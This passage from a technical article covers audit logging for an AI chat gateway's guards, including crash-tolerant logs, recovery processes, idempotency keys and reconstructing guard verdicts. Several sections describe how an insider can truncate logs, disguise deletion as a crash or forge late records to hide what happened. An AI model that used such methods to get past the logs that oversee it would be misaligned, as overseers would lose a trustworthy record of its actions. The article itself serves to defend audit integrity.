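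A gateway could use snapshots to show that the output guard had started. They would not justify calling the span "failed", though, because the guard might have returned a verdict between the last snapshot and the crash.

Developers can also write their own span processor. The specification defines an OnStart function, which the library calls whenever a span begins, and a gateway could use it to write a start record. However, the specification advises against blocking in this function because it runs on the same thread as the work being measured, and waiting for a disk sync would block that thread. A processor that follows the advice therefore can't guarantee that the start record is durable before the stage begins.

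A change to how OpenTelemetry handles events may help a little. An application can attach events to a span, such as "guard check started", but these may leave the application only with the span. OpenTelemetry's *Deprecating Span Events API* tells developers to write new events as log records linked to the span instead. The change is mainly meant to avoid maintaining two ways of recording events, but a log record can also be sent before the span ends. It can still be lost from a buffer, so an operator that needs the write-before-act rule should write the gateway's start records directly to the audit log.

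### A policy check that remained "queued"

Terraform Enterprise, which companies use to manage cloud infrastructure, shows that start and finish entries are not enough if they are later lost from the log. It can run a policy check, which, much like a guard, tests a planned change against the company's rules. A successful check leaves three audit entries with the actions "created", "queued" and "passed".

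HashiCorp, which makes the software, documents a fault in versions before v202402-1. A log entry longer than 32 kilobytes could crash fluent-bit, the separate program that processes the logs, and temporarily stop log processing. The log of a successful policy check might then contain only the "queued" entry.

The check had passed, and the application had written an entry to record it. With that entry missing, someone who read the last remaining one as the current status would think the check was still waiting. If the planned change had already gone ahead, they might report that it had bypassed the policy.

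A check can't be queued before it has been created, so a trace with a "queued" entry but no "created" entry has lost at least one record. The "passed" entry may have been lost too, so its absence is no evidence that the check failed to finish. An investigator who finds one impossible gap in a trace should be more cautious about drawing conclusions from the others.

Long entries triggered the losses, so a policy check with unusually long output was more likely to disappear than a routine one. Other entries written while fluent-bit was down would also have been lost. HashiCorp raised the limit to 128 kilobytes, which makes the fault rarer, but longer entries could still trigger it.

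A second possible cause, according to HashiCorp, is that the Linux logging service, journald, limits how quickly programs can write to the log and discards the excess. It records how many lines it discarded, in messages such as "19 output lines suppressed", but not their contents. Operators who rely on missing records as evidence need to check every program between the gateway and the final log for similar limits.

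### Truncation disguised as a crash

The records discussed so far were lost by accident, but an attacker can also delete records deliberately and make the loss look accidental, because a crash is expected to remove the newest ones. Suppose someone takes over the gateway and wants to hide what they did in the last minute. They delete that minute of the log and then cut the power. An investigator later finds a crashed machine whose log ends early, which is what an ordinary crash might leave.

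A hash chain doesn't reveal that the last records were removed, because the shortened chain is still valid. One authentication code covering all the records can protect a log against simple truncation. The machine computes each new code from the new record and the previous code, then deletes the previous code. An attacker who removes the last records has no valid code for the shorter log.

A crash weakens this protection too. The machine might have stored the new code but not the new record, or deleted the old code before storing the new one. An investigator who treats every such mismatch as tampering would often raise a false alarm after a power cut, but accepting mismatches after a crash may also mean accepting a log that someone has deliberately truncated.

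Blass and Noubir (2017), in *Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance*, call this a crash attack and show that earlier logging schemes with forward integrity were vulnerable to it. Their scheme, SLiC, encrypts each record and writes it to a random-looking position in the file. A verifier who holds the secret starting value can recompute the positions, but an attacker who reads the file can't tell which records are the newest.

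For example, suppose a file contains six encrypted records in this order:

```
place in file     1   2   3   4   5   6
event stored      4   1   6   3   5   2
```

The attacker wants to remove events 5 and 6, which would be in the last two places of an ordinary log. In this log, the last two places hold events 5 and 2, so deleting them removes event 2 and leaves event 6. A crash would have removed the newest events, so the verifier can identify the loss as an attack when it finds event 2 missing and event 6 still there.

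An attacker who picked two records at random would have a one in 15 chance of hitting exactly the last two. With 1,000 records, the chance of picking exactly the last five is about one in 8 trillion. SLiC makes it hard for an attacker to disguise the destruction of records, but doesn't prevent the destruction itself.

Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li (2019), in *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack*, show that this defence fails against an insider who can watch the file. The insider compares the file before and after each new event to see which places changed. They can then restore the file to an earlier state and crash the machine. The manager in the earlier example might well have such access.

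Their alternative uses two keys, one that changes with every event and one that changes at random intervals. The first is of limited use after a crash, which may have interrupted its latest change. The second changes less often, so a crash is less likely to interrupt it, and an attacker who restores the log to a point before the second key's last change risks exposure. This reduces the attacker's chance of success but doesn't eliminate it. The keys must also be in a small protected memory that the insider can't read until they take over the machine. Avizheh and colleagues show that without some such assumption, no scheme that relies only on the verifier's secret key can withstand this attacker.

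SLiC encrypts and shuffles the log, so searching for a word requires recovering the whole file first. The two-key scheme leaves the records readable, which is more convenient for an audit log that investigators search regularly.

Without adopting either scheme, an operator can borrow a simpler idea from Avizheh and colleagues, who use an upper limit on how many events a normal crash can destroy. The operator can estimate this limit from the buffers and caches in its own system. A gateway that writes 1,800 records a second and syncs them every 10 milliseconds should have only about 20 unsynced records at any time. Suppose an outside monitor reached the gateway at 10:04:30 and failed to reach it a second later, but the log ends at 10:04:12. At that rate, about 32,400 records are missing from those 18 seconds. A crash alone can't explain such a loss, so either the log had already stopped working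 or somebody removed the records.

The same calculation shows another advantage of frequent syncs. If the gateway buffered records for a minute, an attacker could remove the last minute of the log and the loss would still be consistent with a crash.

Recovering the missing records is a separate problem. *Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs* (Blass and Noubir, 2019) proposes a coding scheme for a log that must protect its old records and recover from crashes. For most gateways, keeping a second copy of the log on another machine is probably easier to manage.

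### Finding gaps

An operator can look for partial traces by checking which traces are still open after a set deadline. The deadline should be based on the time limits for each stage. If the gateway allows 5 seconds for each of two guards, 60 seconds for each of up to two model attempts, and 30 seconds for release, a request can take at most 160 seconds. Any trace still open after three minutes needs an explanation.

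Coralogix's *Root span states and incomplete traces* describes a deadline of this kind in a commercial monitoring product. For the first five minutes, the product labels a trace that has not fully arrived "Incomplete trace", because the request may still be running or its spans may be waiting in a batch. If the span for the whole request is still missing after five minutes, the label changes to "Missing root spans". Coralogix adds a placeholder for the missing span and tells the reader that it is reconstructed.

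The new label shows what is missing but not why. Coralogix lists several possible causes, including a service that never produced the span, a network failure and a service that shut down before sending it. A trace can also keep the label "Incomplete trace" after five minutes if the main span arrived but others did not. Because that label can mean either that spans may still arrive or that something is wrong, a gateway would do better with separate labels for requests in progress and overdue requests.

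A deadline can't detect a request that left no records or a gap in the middle of a trace that has a terminal record. Sequence numbers within a trace reveal such gaps. A gateway can also number all the records each writer produces, across traces. If gateway-2 writes records 88,410 to 88,412 and the log lacks 88,411, the operator knows a record is missing even if it was the last one in its trace.

These numbers also help explain a trace that stops at record 6. If gateway-2 kept writing records for other requests and its own numbers have no gap, the log probably hasn't lost record 7. The request is more likely to have hung or ended when the client disconnected. If a number is missing, the operator should suspect a lost record first. The method doesn't help when the writer crashes, because there is no later record to reveal the gap.

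Counts kept by other systems can reveal losses that leave no gap in the numbering. Touffet and Olivier, in *How we measure data completeness at scale*, describe how the monitoring company Datadog counts the data passing through its own systems. Datadog divides each route into segments, and its software reports each item's identifier to a separate counting system when the item enters a segment and again when it leaves. If ten items entered and nine left, the segment is 90% complete. Datadog groups the counts into 60-second periods by when each item first reached it, so a delayed item still counts towards the right minute.

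The counting system does not use the message queues it monitors, since it would otherwise fail with them. Touffet and Olivier report that it kept working during a major failure of one of those queues. To limit overhead, it tracks only a sample of the items individually and counts the rest in totals. This is enough to locate a fault in a busy system, but an audit needs to identify every missing request.

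The energy company can compare its log with the model provider's records in the same way, minute by minute. Equal totals don't prove that the log is complete, because errors can cancel out. If the gateway crashed just before sending five messages, the log would contain five model-call starts for messages the provider never received. If an engineer also bypassed the gateway five times in the same period, the totals would match. Matching calls by identifier would expose all ten discrepancies, provided the gateway sends an identifier with each call and the provider keeps it.

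The provider's records cover only the model call, so the operator needs the chat application's list of received answers to check for a missing release record. If that list contains an answer to request 7f3a and the gateway's trace ends at record 6, the customer may have received a text with no recorded verdict.

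## Closing and correcting a trace by adding records

An operator who finds a partial trace will want to settle it, if only to keep the same request from appearing on every later list of overdue traces. The operator should do this by adding a different kind of record from the missing one, which shows who wrote it, when, and on what evidence. If somebody instead writes the missing record 7 an hour later and guesses the verdict, it will look exactly like a record that the gateway wrote at the time.

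### The bookkeeper's reversing entry

Bookkeepers were correcting records by adding entries long before programmers were. A bookkeeper who has entered $450 instead of $45 leaves the mistake in the ledger, adds an entry of −$450 to cancel it, and then enters $45. The total is right, and an auditor can still find the mistake. Accounting software does the same. According to Frappe's *Immutable Ledger*, when a user cancels an invoice, the ERPNext program keeps the original entries and adds matching reversals.

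Helland (2007), in *Accountants Don’t Use Erasers*, describes many kinds of computing in these terms. Observations stay in the record permanently, while programs calculate results from them on demand or keep a running total. *Event sourcing* builds a whole application this way. The application stores every change as an event and computes its current state by applying the events in order, which programmers call a fold. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) applies the design to AI agents, with the event log as the source of truth.

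In a gateway, a request's current status becomes a *derived view* that the operator can delete and recompute from the log.

A correction in a gateway's log has to name the record it replaces, because a reversing entry can cancel an amount of money but not a verdict. Suppose gateway-2 applied policy 13 for an hour, but a faulty setting made it write "policy 12" in every record. The operator can add one correction that identifies those records, gives the right version and names the employee who found the error. The software that reads the log must then check for corrections, because the old records still contain "policy 12".

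### How a recovery process closes a trace

Unfinished traces are too common for people to settle by hand, so the operator runs a *recovery process*, a separate program that searches the log at regular intervals. It does the following:

1. **Find overdue traces.** It lists every trace that has no terminal record and has passed its deadline, which was three minutes in the earlier example.
2. **Check the worker's lease.** A lease is a temporary claim on a request, which the gateway process must keep renewing. If the lease is still valid, the recovery process leaves the trace alone. If it has expired, the recovery process takes over the claim.
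3. **Look for evidence outside the log.** If the trace stops during the model call, the recovery process can ask the provider about the call, using the provider's request identifier if the gateway has stored it. If the trace stops later, the chat application's list of received answers may help.
4. **Add a closing record.** It reads the trace once more, in case a record has just arrived, and then adds a record with its own name, the evidence and the outcome. The outcome is "unknown" unless the evidence supports something better.

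A worker may still be alive after its lease expires, because the process may have frozen for a minute and then tried to continue. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software around a model, compares two ways to ensure that only one process writes to a log. A lock file is simple, but a crashed process leaves the file behind and another process has to take it over, which can go wrong if two try at once. A lease avoids this if the program checks the expiry time at every write.

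A gateway can combine that check with the write-before-act rule. If the log store refuses start records from a worker whose lease has expired, that worker can't release an answer after the recovery process has closed the trace. The store should still accept the worker's late finish records, because they describe work that has already happened.

The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for a system of AI agents that analyse biological data. If an analysis is interrupted, the system checks its stored state, recent activity, current owner, session lock and last checkpoint (a saved point from which work can continue). It resumes only from a valid checkpoint and keeps the same run identifier. It does not resume just because a worker is missing, and it does not treat a closed user connection as a finished analysis. The published benchmarks measure how accurately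 the system answers biology questions, so they don't show how often its recovery succeeds.

A long analysis is worth resuming, but a customer with a question about a bill will have left the chat within ten minutes. A gateway can usually just close the trace, with a record like this one:

```
request     91c4
sequence    recovery-1/318
stage       output guard
event       closing
time        2026-04-14T12:10:00.000Z
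writer      recovery-1
version     recovery 1.3
follows     record 6 from gateway-2
evidence    lease expired 12:00:30; gateway-2 unreachable
outcome     unknown
```

The recovery process uses its own sequence numbers, because if it took number 7 in the gateway's sequence and the gateway's record 7 arrived later, the trace would have two records with the same number. The record it adds to close the trace isn't a terminal record, since nobody observed how the request ended.

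The recovery process can crash too. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for AI agents, computes what to do next from its log alone. A recovery process built this way can start again after a crash, because any trace it has already closed contains a closing record.

The choice of outcome needs care, because a record can state a definite outcome that is false. In three tests, Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in his own software. The software immediately reported "aborted before completion", but each time the command kept running and finished its work. After a crash, the same software makes the opposite mistake, marking calls that never started as "outcome unknown". That mistake is safer because it leads only to an unnecessary check.

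*AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents revise their own tools while they work. This system treats cancellation more cautiously. A request to cancel doesn't immediately stop an operation running in a separate thread, so the system waits for the operation to end before letting anything else use the same files. It also records the token usage of an interrupted model call as "unknown" instead of zero, and keeps counting its estimate of that usage against the budget until there is evidence of the real figure.

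### A finish record that arrives late

The closing record above belongs to 91c4, a second request to the energy company's gateway. The output guard started at 12:00:00. Half a second later, gateway-2 lost its network connection and switched to the reserve log on its own disk. The guard returned "block" at 12:00:01, and gateway-2 saved a record of that decision just before its power failed.

The recovery process runs every ten minutes. At 12:10 it found the trace, could not reach gateway-2 and closed the trace as unknown. At 12:12 an engineer restarted gateway-2, which copied its reserve log to the main one. The end of the trace now looks like this:

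| Arrived | Happened | Writer | Record | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | 12:00:00 | gateway-2 | 6, output guard start | |
| 12:10:00 | 12:10:00 | recovery-1 | closing record | unknown |
| 12:12:00 | 12:00:01 | gateway-2 | 7, output guard finish | block |

The log store adds the arrival time, because gateway-2 can't know when its record will get there. The derived view then needs a rule for choosing between "unknown" and "block":

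```
verdict(step, as_of):
    take the step's records that arrived by as_of
    if there are finish records from the process that ran the step:
        return their outcome if they agree, otherwise "conflict"
    if there are closing records:
        return the outcome of the latest one
    return "open"
```

This rule ranks a first-hand record above an inferred one, regardless of which arrived first. A simpler rule that always uses the newest record would also give "block" here, but only because the closing record happened to arrive first. If the closing record had been delayed until 12:13, the simpler rule would have replaced a known verdict with "unknown".

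The rule can answer two different questions:

- **What did we believe at 12:11?** Only the first two records had arrived, so the verdict was unknown. The company couldn't rule out a release either, because gateway-2 might have recorded one in its reserve log.
- **What do we believe now?** The output guard blocked the draft. The reserve log ends at record 7, so gateway-2 had not begun to release anything. On its next run, at 12:20, the recovery process can add a second closing record with that conclusion.

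The 12:11 answer still matters after the company has a better one, because somebody may have acted on it. If an employee told the customer at 12:11 that the company didn't know what had happened to the request, that was true at the time. Fowler's *Temporal Patterns* gives a similar example from payroll. A company pays an employee on 25 February at the rate in its records and later learns that the rate was wrong. If the tax authorities ask about the payment, the company needs the rate it had on record that day. Fowler therefore distinguishes actual time, when something happened, from record time, when the system recorded it. Beck's *When Did It Happen?* gives a question that requires both: "What address for Tuesday did I use on Wednesday?" Some event-sourcing software already stores both times. Arkency's *Fixing the past and dealing with the future using bi-temporal EventSourcing* shows how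 the RailsEventStore library does this.

Preferring first-hand records also creates an opportunity for fraud. A manager who dislikes a verdict of "unknown" could add a false record 7 in gateway-2's name, with the outcome "allow" and a time of 12:00:01. If the log has a hash chain, the false record must come after the closing record, so an investigator can at least identify it as late. The derived view should accept a late record as first-hand only if it has a valid authentication code from gateway-2 and fits that machine's record numbering.

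### Running the guard again

The recovery process might try to replace a missing verdict by sending the draft through the output guard again. Suppose it did this at 12:10 and the guard returned "allow". If the recovery process wrote that result as record 7, the log would show that the guard had allowed the draft at noon, when the guard had blocked it.

A guard that uses a language model may give a different verdict if it runs again on the same input, and the operator may have changed the policy since the first run. *LogAct* (2026), a design for agents that coordinate through a shared log, notes that a log of inputs alone is not enough to recover an agent, because agents can also respond differently to the same input.

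Recovery systems avoid this problem by storing results as well as inputs. When *AgentRewind* (2026) takes an agent back to a checkpoint, it restores the recorded model answers and tool results without calling the model or the tools again. Everything after the checkpoint runs live and may turn out differently. A gateway can likewise reuse a logged verdict, but if the verdict is missing, it can only make a new one.

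A rerun therefore needs its own start and finish records, with a new step identifier, the current time, the version of the guard that ran, and a reference to the original step. For request 91c4, the derived view would then contain an original verdict of "block" and a later verdict of "allow". If the company had released the draft because of the rerun, the trace would also show the release, and the company would have reason to review it when the real record 7 arrived at 12:12.

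### Effects that may or may not have happened

Running a guard twice usually does no harm beyond the extra computation, but running an action twice can. Suppose the energy company's model issues a $40 refund. The gateway writes the start record, sends the instruction to the payment service and crashes before it gets a reply. The instruction may have been lost on the way, or the service may have paid the refund without its reply reaching the gateway. The trace is identical in both cases. If the gateway sends the instruction again, the customer may receive $80, and if it doesn't, the customer may receive nothing.

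Databases have a similar problem when one change affects several of them. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a transaction as a change that happens completely or not at all and survives failures. Databases commonly use *two-phase commit* for transactions across several machines. In the first phase, a coordinator sends each database a request to prepare its part of the change. Once a database confirms that it is prepared, it can no longer cancel its part on its own. In the second phase, the coordinator records the decision and sends every database the instruction to commit or cancel.

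If the coordinator crashes between the phases, a database that agreed to commit is *in doubt*. It can't commit, because another database may have refused, and it can't cancel, because another may already have committed. It has to keep the affected data locked until it receives the coordinator's decision.

The gateway is in doubt about the refund in much the same way, but a payment service or an email system rarely takes part in two-phase commit with its customers, so there is usually no coordinator whose log would settle the question. Gray recommends waiting until the transaction has committed before taking any action in the outside world that can't be undone. The device that performs the action should then record that it has done so and ignore any command to repeat it.

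The modern version of that advice is the *idempotency key*. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The gateway creates a unique key for the refund, saves it in the start record and sends it with the instruction. If the gateway retries after a crash, it sends the same key, and the payment service returns the earlier result without paying again. The step identifier can't serve as the key, because it changes with each retry. The method works only if the payment service supports such keys and stores them long enough.

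*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested these keys by replaying recorded model proposals, such as updating a support ticket, and crashing the software at chosen points. In 200 crash and replay cases, each of three simple configurations repeated the action 117 times. The full configuration, which combined a durable log of actions, idempotency keys and a check of the target system after a crash, never repeated an action.

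Xu then switched off only the check. There were still no repeated actions, but in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the action, the software could not determine whether the action had happened. Keys make a retry safe but don't show whether one is needed. To close the refund's trace with a status other than "unknown", the recovery process has to query the payment service, which may report that the refund happened, that it didn't, or that the outcome can't be determined.

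Whether an action can be repeated by mistake also depends on its design. In a further test with lost or delayed replies, the simple configurations repeated 66 of 100 actions. The other 34 each required a case to be in one state and moved it to another, so a second attempt failed. An instruction to move a customer from tariff A to tariff B is protected in the same way, but a repeated instruction to refund $40 can refund the customer twice.

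The full configuration handled about a seventh as many operations per second as the simplest. When Xu made evidence storage fail, the full configuration left 75 of 100 actions unresolved, because it would not mark an action as complete without evidence. All the tests ran on single machines with a target system that Xu had built, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how a live payment service would behave. The difference between preventing repeats and learning what happened should hold more widely.

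The gateway, not the model, should create the key. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents whose code failed partway through a task, after some of its changes had taken effect. They estimate that 24.6% of such failures led to a harmful recovery (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). In two thirds of the harmful cases in their sample, the agent repeated something it had already done. In a trial of 17 cases, they asked the model to label each operation so that the software could recognise repeats. The labels made little difference, with harm in five cases compared with six without them, because the model tended to give the same operation a new label when it tried again.

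The key could also be derived from the content of the call. This would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries, but it would also have matched changes that the task required in 30 cases. If a customer is owed two separate refunds of $40, a key based on the amount and the account would stop the second one. None of these keys helps when the agent's new attempt does something wrong for the first time, such as ordering the wrong product.

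Current agent systems differ in how they handle actions whose outcome is uncertain. Bioinfoysis ensures that recovery does not publish results or update the system's memory a second time. Zhang and colleagues do not let AgentEvolver resend a message that may already have taken effect until it has looked for evidence of that effect, because a local note that a step is complete does not show what happened at an outside service. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how reliably this recovery works.

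If the customer has already received $80, correcting the log won't recover the extra $40. The company needs a *compensating* action, such as adding $40 to the next bill, with its own start and finish records. It must first confirm that the second refund happened, or the compensation will be a new mistake. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* covers compensations ranging from a plain undo to special procedures for one application. No action can restore the earlier state after an answer has disclosed another customer's address.

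### Slow queries, old formats and wrong views

Computing every status from the log takes time. At 1,800 records a second, the large gateway in the earlier examples adds about 156 million records a day. A program that processes 100,000 records a second needs about 26 minutes to compute the status of every request from one day, and almost a week for a year of requests. Operators therefore keep the derived view in an ordinary database table and update it as records arrive.

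An update to the view can fail halfway. The program that maintains the view has to record how far it has read. If it saves its new position and then crashes before saving the results, it will skip those records for good. Zhang and colleagues require saving the results first, so that after a crash the program processes some records again. The update must then be safe to repeat. A program that adds one to a counter for each block would count some blocks twice, while one that stores the verdict under the request's identifier would only write the same value again.

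Old records keep their original format, so the software has to read every format the log has used. *Audit Trail Best Practices*, from the documentation for the AI model catalogue horde-model-reference, favours making new fields optional, but the software must still interpret a missing field correctly. If the company adds a field in 2027 to mark guards on trial, the field's absence from a 2026 record doesn't mean that the guard was enforcing its verdicts.

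The view can be wrong even when every record is correct. Redgate's *A Primer on Managing Data Bitemporally* gives a sales example in which an entry dated 13 June reverses 4,500 from the day before. A report up to 12 June omits the reversal and gives the wrong total. A report that starts on 13 June includes the reversal without the sale it cancels. Storing both the date an entry applies to and the date it was recorded avoids this. The same error could affect a gateway's daily figures if a guard starts at 23:59 and the recovery process closes the trace after midnight.

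horde-model-reference suggests a useful test, which is to rebuild the state from the log and compare it with the current files. A mismatch doesn't show which of the two is wrong. That system continues to accept changes when its audit log fails, so the log may have missed one.

An error in the view is easy to repair. TigerBeetle's *One for the Treble, Two for the Time* (2026) recommends separating recording from reporting so that the operator can fix such mistakes without altering the log. But a corrected program may no longer reproduce what an employee's screen showed at 12:11. To reproduce it exactly, the company also has to keep the old version of the program and a record of when it was in use.

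## Reconstructing what a guard decided

Record 7 of request 7f3a shows that the output guard blocked the draft answer. To find out why, or whether the guard was right, an investigator needs to know what went into the verdict. A guard's verdict, like the screen the employee saw at 12:11, depends on software and settings that the company may have changed since.

### What a verdict depends on

A guard behaves like a mathematical function: it takes several inputs and returns a verdict. Many guards compute a score first and then compare it with a threshold:

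```
score   = guard(input, context, version, policy)
verdict = "block" if score >= threshold, otherwise "allow"
```

Suppose the energy company's output guard scores each draft from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to reveal another customer's personal data. It gave draft p3 a score of 0.74. The threshold was 0.70, so the guard blocked the draft. To explain that verdict later, the company needs a record of every part of the calculation:

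| Part | What to record | For draft p3 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The exact text that the guard received | p3 and its digest |
| Context | Everything else the guard read, such as earlier messages or account data | The customer's own name and address |
| Version | The guard's software version and, if it uses a model, the exact model | output-guard 3.1 |
| Policy | A version number, with a stored copy of that version | policy 12 |
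| Threshold | The value in force | 0.70 |
| Result | The score and the verdict | 0.74, block |

The version numbers are useful only if the company keeps the versions they refer to. If it has deleted policy 12, someone reading the log can tell that policy 12 applied but not what it prohibited.

Context is the easiest part to overlook. The output guard can't detect another customer's address without the current customer's address to compare it with, so it looks up the current customer's address in the billing system. If that customer moves house in May, the same lookup in September returns a different address, and the guard might reach a different verdict on the same draft. The gateway therefore needs to store a copy of what the guard read, alongside the drafts in the payload store.

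### Old scores and new thresholds

In June, the company raises the output guard's threshold to 0.80 because it thinks the guard blocks too many harmless drafts. In September, the customer complains about the refusal. The investigator finds a score of 0.74 in the log and a threshold of 0.80 in the settings, and concludes that the guard should have allowed the draft. If the log also contains the verdict, the investigator may report a malfunction that never happened. If it contains only the score, the investigator may think that the customer received another person's address.

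Statistics can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the guard blocked 150 drafts on one day in April, and 40 of them scored at least 0.70 but less than 0.80. A program that applies the September threshold to the April scores will report 110 blocks instead of 150, because it counts how many of those drafts the company would block under its new setting.

The policy number doesn't prevent these mistakes if employees can change the threshold without issuing a new policy. A dated history of the settings helps, and is also a good place to record who approved each change. But a gateway may apply a change late. If an employee raises the threshold at 14:00 and gateway-2 loads the new value only when it restarts at midnight, the history gives the wrong threshold for ten hours of verdicts. Writing the threshold into every verdict avoids this problem and takes a few bytes.

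### When a missing field leaves no answer

The earlier result from Nian and colleagues about missing fields applies here. Let π be a rule that a program can check, such as "the guard blocks every draft whose score reaches the threshold in force". Let F_π be the fields needed to check it, which in this example are the score, the threshold and the verdict. Let S_π be the nonempty set of steps whose records could supply those fields. If some field in F_π is missing from the records of every step in S_π, then π is undecidable from that log.

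To decide the rule, an auditor needs every field in F_π and can find them only in the combined records of the steps in S_π. If a field is missing from all of those records, the auditor can't decide the rule. For example, if the rule depends on thresholds that a company never recorded, logging ten million verdicts instead of ten doesn't help the company check it.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a deep result. It is useful mainly before anything has gone wrong. They suggest measuring the fraction of an operator's rules that can be decided from the log, which the operator can do by listing the rules and checking the record format against each one. If a field is missing, the operator can add it for future requests, but can't add it to past records unless another source has preserved the information.

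A log can contain every required field and still lead to the wrong answer, because a field can be false. Every field was filled in when the faulty setting made gateway-2 write "policy 12" while it applied policy 13. Some rules are also too vague for a program to check from any set of fields. For example, "Do not disclose anything that could identify a customer" requires judgement about the text itself.

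### Reading, recomputing and rerunning

An investigator can reconstruct a verdict in three ways, and each supports a different conclusion:

- *Reading the recorded verdict* shows what the guard decided, provided that the record is accurate and nobody has altered it. It doesn't show how the guard arrived at the verdict.
- *Recomputing a fixed rule* from the recorded inputs shows what the rule should have returned. If that differs from the recorded verdict, there is a fault in the record, the stored inputs or the software.
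- *Rerunning a classifier or language model* shows how the model judges the text now. The result can differ from the original even if nothing was wrong with either run.

Some verdicts can be only partly reproduced. The output guard's score of 0.74 came from a model, but a fixed rule compared it with the threshold of 0.70. An investigator can therefore confirm that the verdict follows from the score without being able to reproduce the score.

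Recomputing a decision requires the guard's inputs as well as the text of its rule. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested guards of this kind, which they call gates, on a simulated airline's customer-service agent. Before the agent changes a booking, each gate checks the proposed change against one of the airline's rules. They define a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". It calls no model and changes nothing, so the same inputs always give the same verdict.

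The database state is the difficult input to reconstruct because it changes. Whether a customer may cancel a reservation depends partly on whether they have already taken any of the flights. An investigator who recomputes the verdict a month later from the current database may wrongly conclude that the gate should have rejected a cancellation that was permissible at the time. To prevent this, the log needs to include the values the gate read, or the operator needs a database that can return its earlier state.

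An exact match also doesn't show that the verdict was right. Reddy and colleagues compared the gates' rejections with the correct solutions to the tasks. One gate was meant to stop agents from charging the wrong amount for baggage. It rejected 42 calls, but only two of those calls were mistakes. An investigator who recomputed the 42 verdicts would match them all, even though 40 were wrong.

### Logging a decision so that others can recompute it

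Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* documents a mature format for this purpose. Open Policy Agent is a program that other software consults for policy decisions, such as whether a user may open a page. In the documentation's example, a program asks whether to allow a request to read "/salary/bob", and the answer is "true". The log entry includes the following:

- *decision_id*, an identifier that Open Policy Agent also returns to the program that asked, so that the program can store it with whatever it did next.
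- *bundles* and their *revision*, which identify the policy files in use at that moment.
- *path*, the particular policy that the program consulted.
- *input*, the data that the program sent.
- *result*, the decision.
- *nd_builtin_cache*, the results of any functions that might return something different next time.

A policy may call a function that fetches data from another server, and the reply could change within minutes. In the last field, Open Policy Agent can store each such call with its arguments and result, so someone replaying the decision can supply the old reply instead of querying the server again. If the energy company's address check were a fixed rule, the company could store the billing system's reply this way and recompute the verdict even after the customer had moved.

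Replies from other servers can be very large, and if a log entry containing them exceeds the upload limit, Open Policy Agent removes them and keeps the rest. The entry still records the verdict, but an investigator may no longer be able to recompute it. The documentation describes no marker for this removal, so the investigator would have to read the policy to find out whether it called another server.

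Operators can also remove passwords and other sensitive data from an entry before it leaves the program. The entry then lists the fields that were erased or replaced, so a reader can still see that the decision had a password among its inputs. This is a good model for a gateway, because without the list an empty field could mean either that there was no input or that someone removed it.

Finally, some decisions leave no log entry. An operator can write a rule that drops certain entries, such as every "allow" for a particular service, and can set a maximum number of entries per second. Open Policy Agent discards any entries above that limit. An investigator also needs those settings before concluding that nobody requested a missing decision.

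### What two guardrail products record

Products made for AI guards don't necessarily record as much. ai-tool-guard's *Complete Audit Trail* describes a library that checks an AI application's tool calls against a developer's rules. Each decision record contains the verdict, the tool's name, the rules that matched, a risk level, details about the user, a written reason and a flag for dry runs. The record omits the tool's arguments and the policy version.

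Without the arguments, an investigator can see that the guard allowed "readDocument" but not which document the application read. The library apparently numbers the rules itself, since the sample log calls them "allow-1", "deny-1" and "require-approval-1" but the sample code gives them no names. If a developer later adds or rearranges rules, "allow-1" may refer to a different one, and the record has no policy version to show which rule applied.

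When a call needs a person's approval, the record has the verdict "require-approval". It has no field for the person's answer, and the documentation says that the approver's identity is available from a separate part of the program. A developer who stores only the standard records will know that the guard required approval but not whether anyone gave it. The documentation's checklist also says that the application logs every tool call, but when a write to the log fails, the sample code only prints a message to the error console and continues.

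Aegis, the gateway for agents' tool calls mentioned earlier, records more of the input. According to Nian and colleagues, it stores the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision, which can be "allow", "block" or "pending" (waiting for a person). Their description doesn't mention a policy version.

| Part of the verdict | Open Policy Agent | ai-tool-guard | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
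| Input | Yes, unless erased or replaced | Tool name without arguments | Tool name and full arguments |
| Context | Stored replies, unless too large | Details about the user | Session details |
| Software version | Yes | No | Not mentioned |
| Policy version | Yes | No, only the matching rules | Not mentioned |
| Verdict | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three formats let an investigator read a verdict, but only Open Policy Agent's clearly provides what is needed to recompute it. A developer using either of the others could add the policy version as an extra field, but would need to do so before the first policy change.

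### Why a rerun can give another answer

A guard that uses a model is harder to reproduce, partly because the model may no longer be available. If a provider has retired the model behind output-guard 3.1, the company can run only its successor, which may have different training and a different scoring scale. A company that runs its own guards can avoid this by keeping the old model files.

Another obstacle is deliberate randomness. Language models usually choose each word at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how much the choices vary. Even at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the most likely candidate, a guard may return different verdicts for the same input.

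The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 + 4 first, it rounds the result to 1,000, then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it adds 4 + 4 first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes how this affects the parallel additions that graphics processors perform when they run a model. Higher precision reduces the differences but may not eliminate them.

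Rounding wouldn't make the result vary between runs if the additions always happened in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why the order can change on a busy server. The server processes several requests together in a batch, and it may arrange the calculation differently depending on the batch's size. A request can therefore get a slightly different result in a different batch, even if repeating the same batch always gives the same result. The output guard's score for p3 may have depended on how many other customers were asking questions at 10:04.

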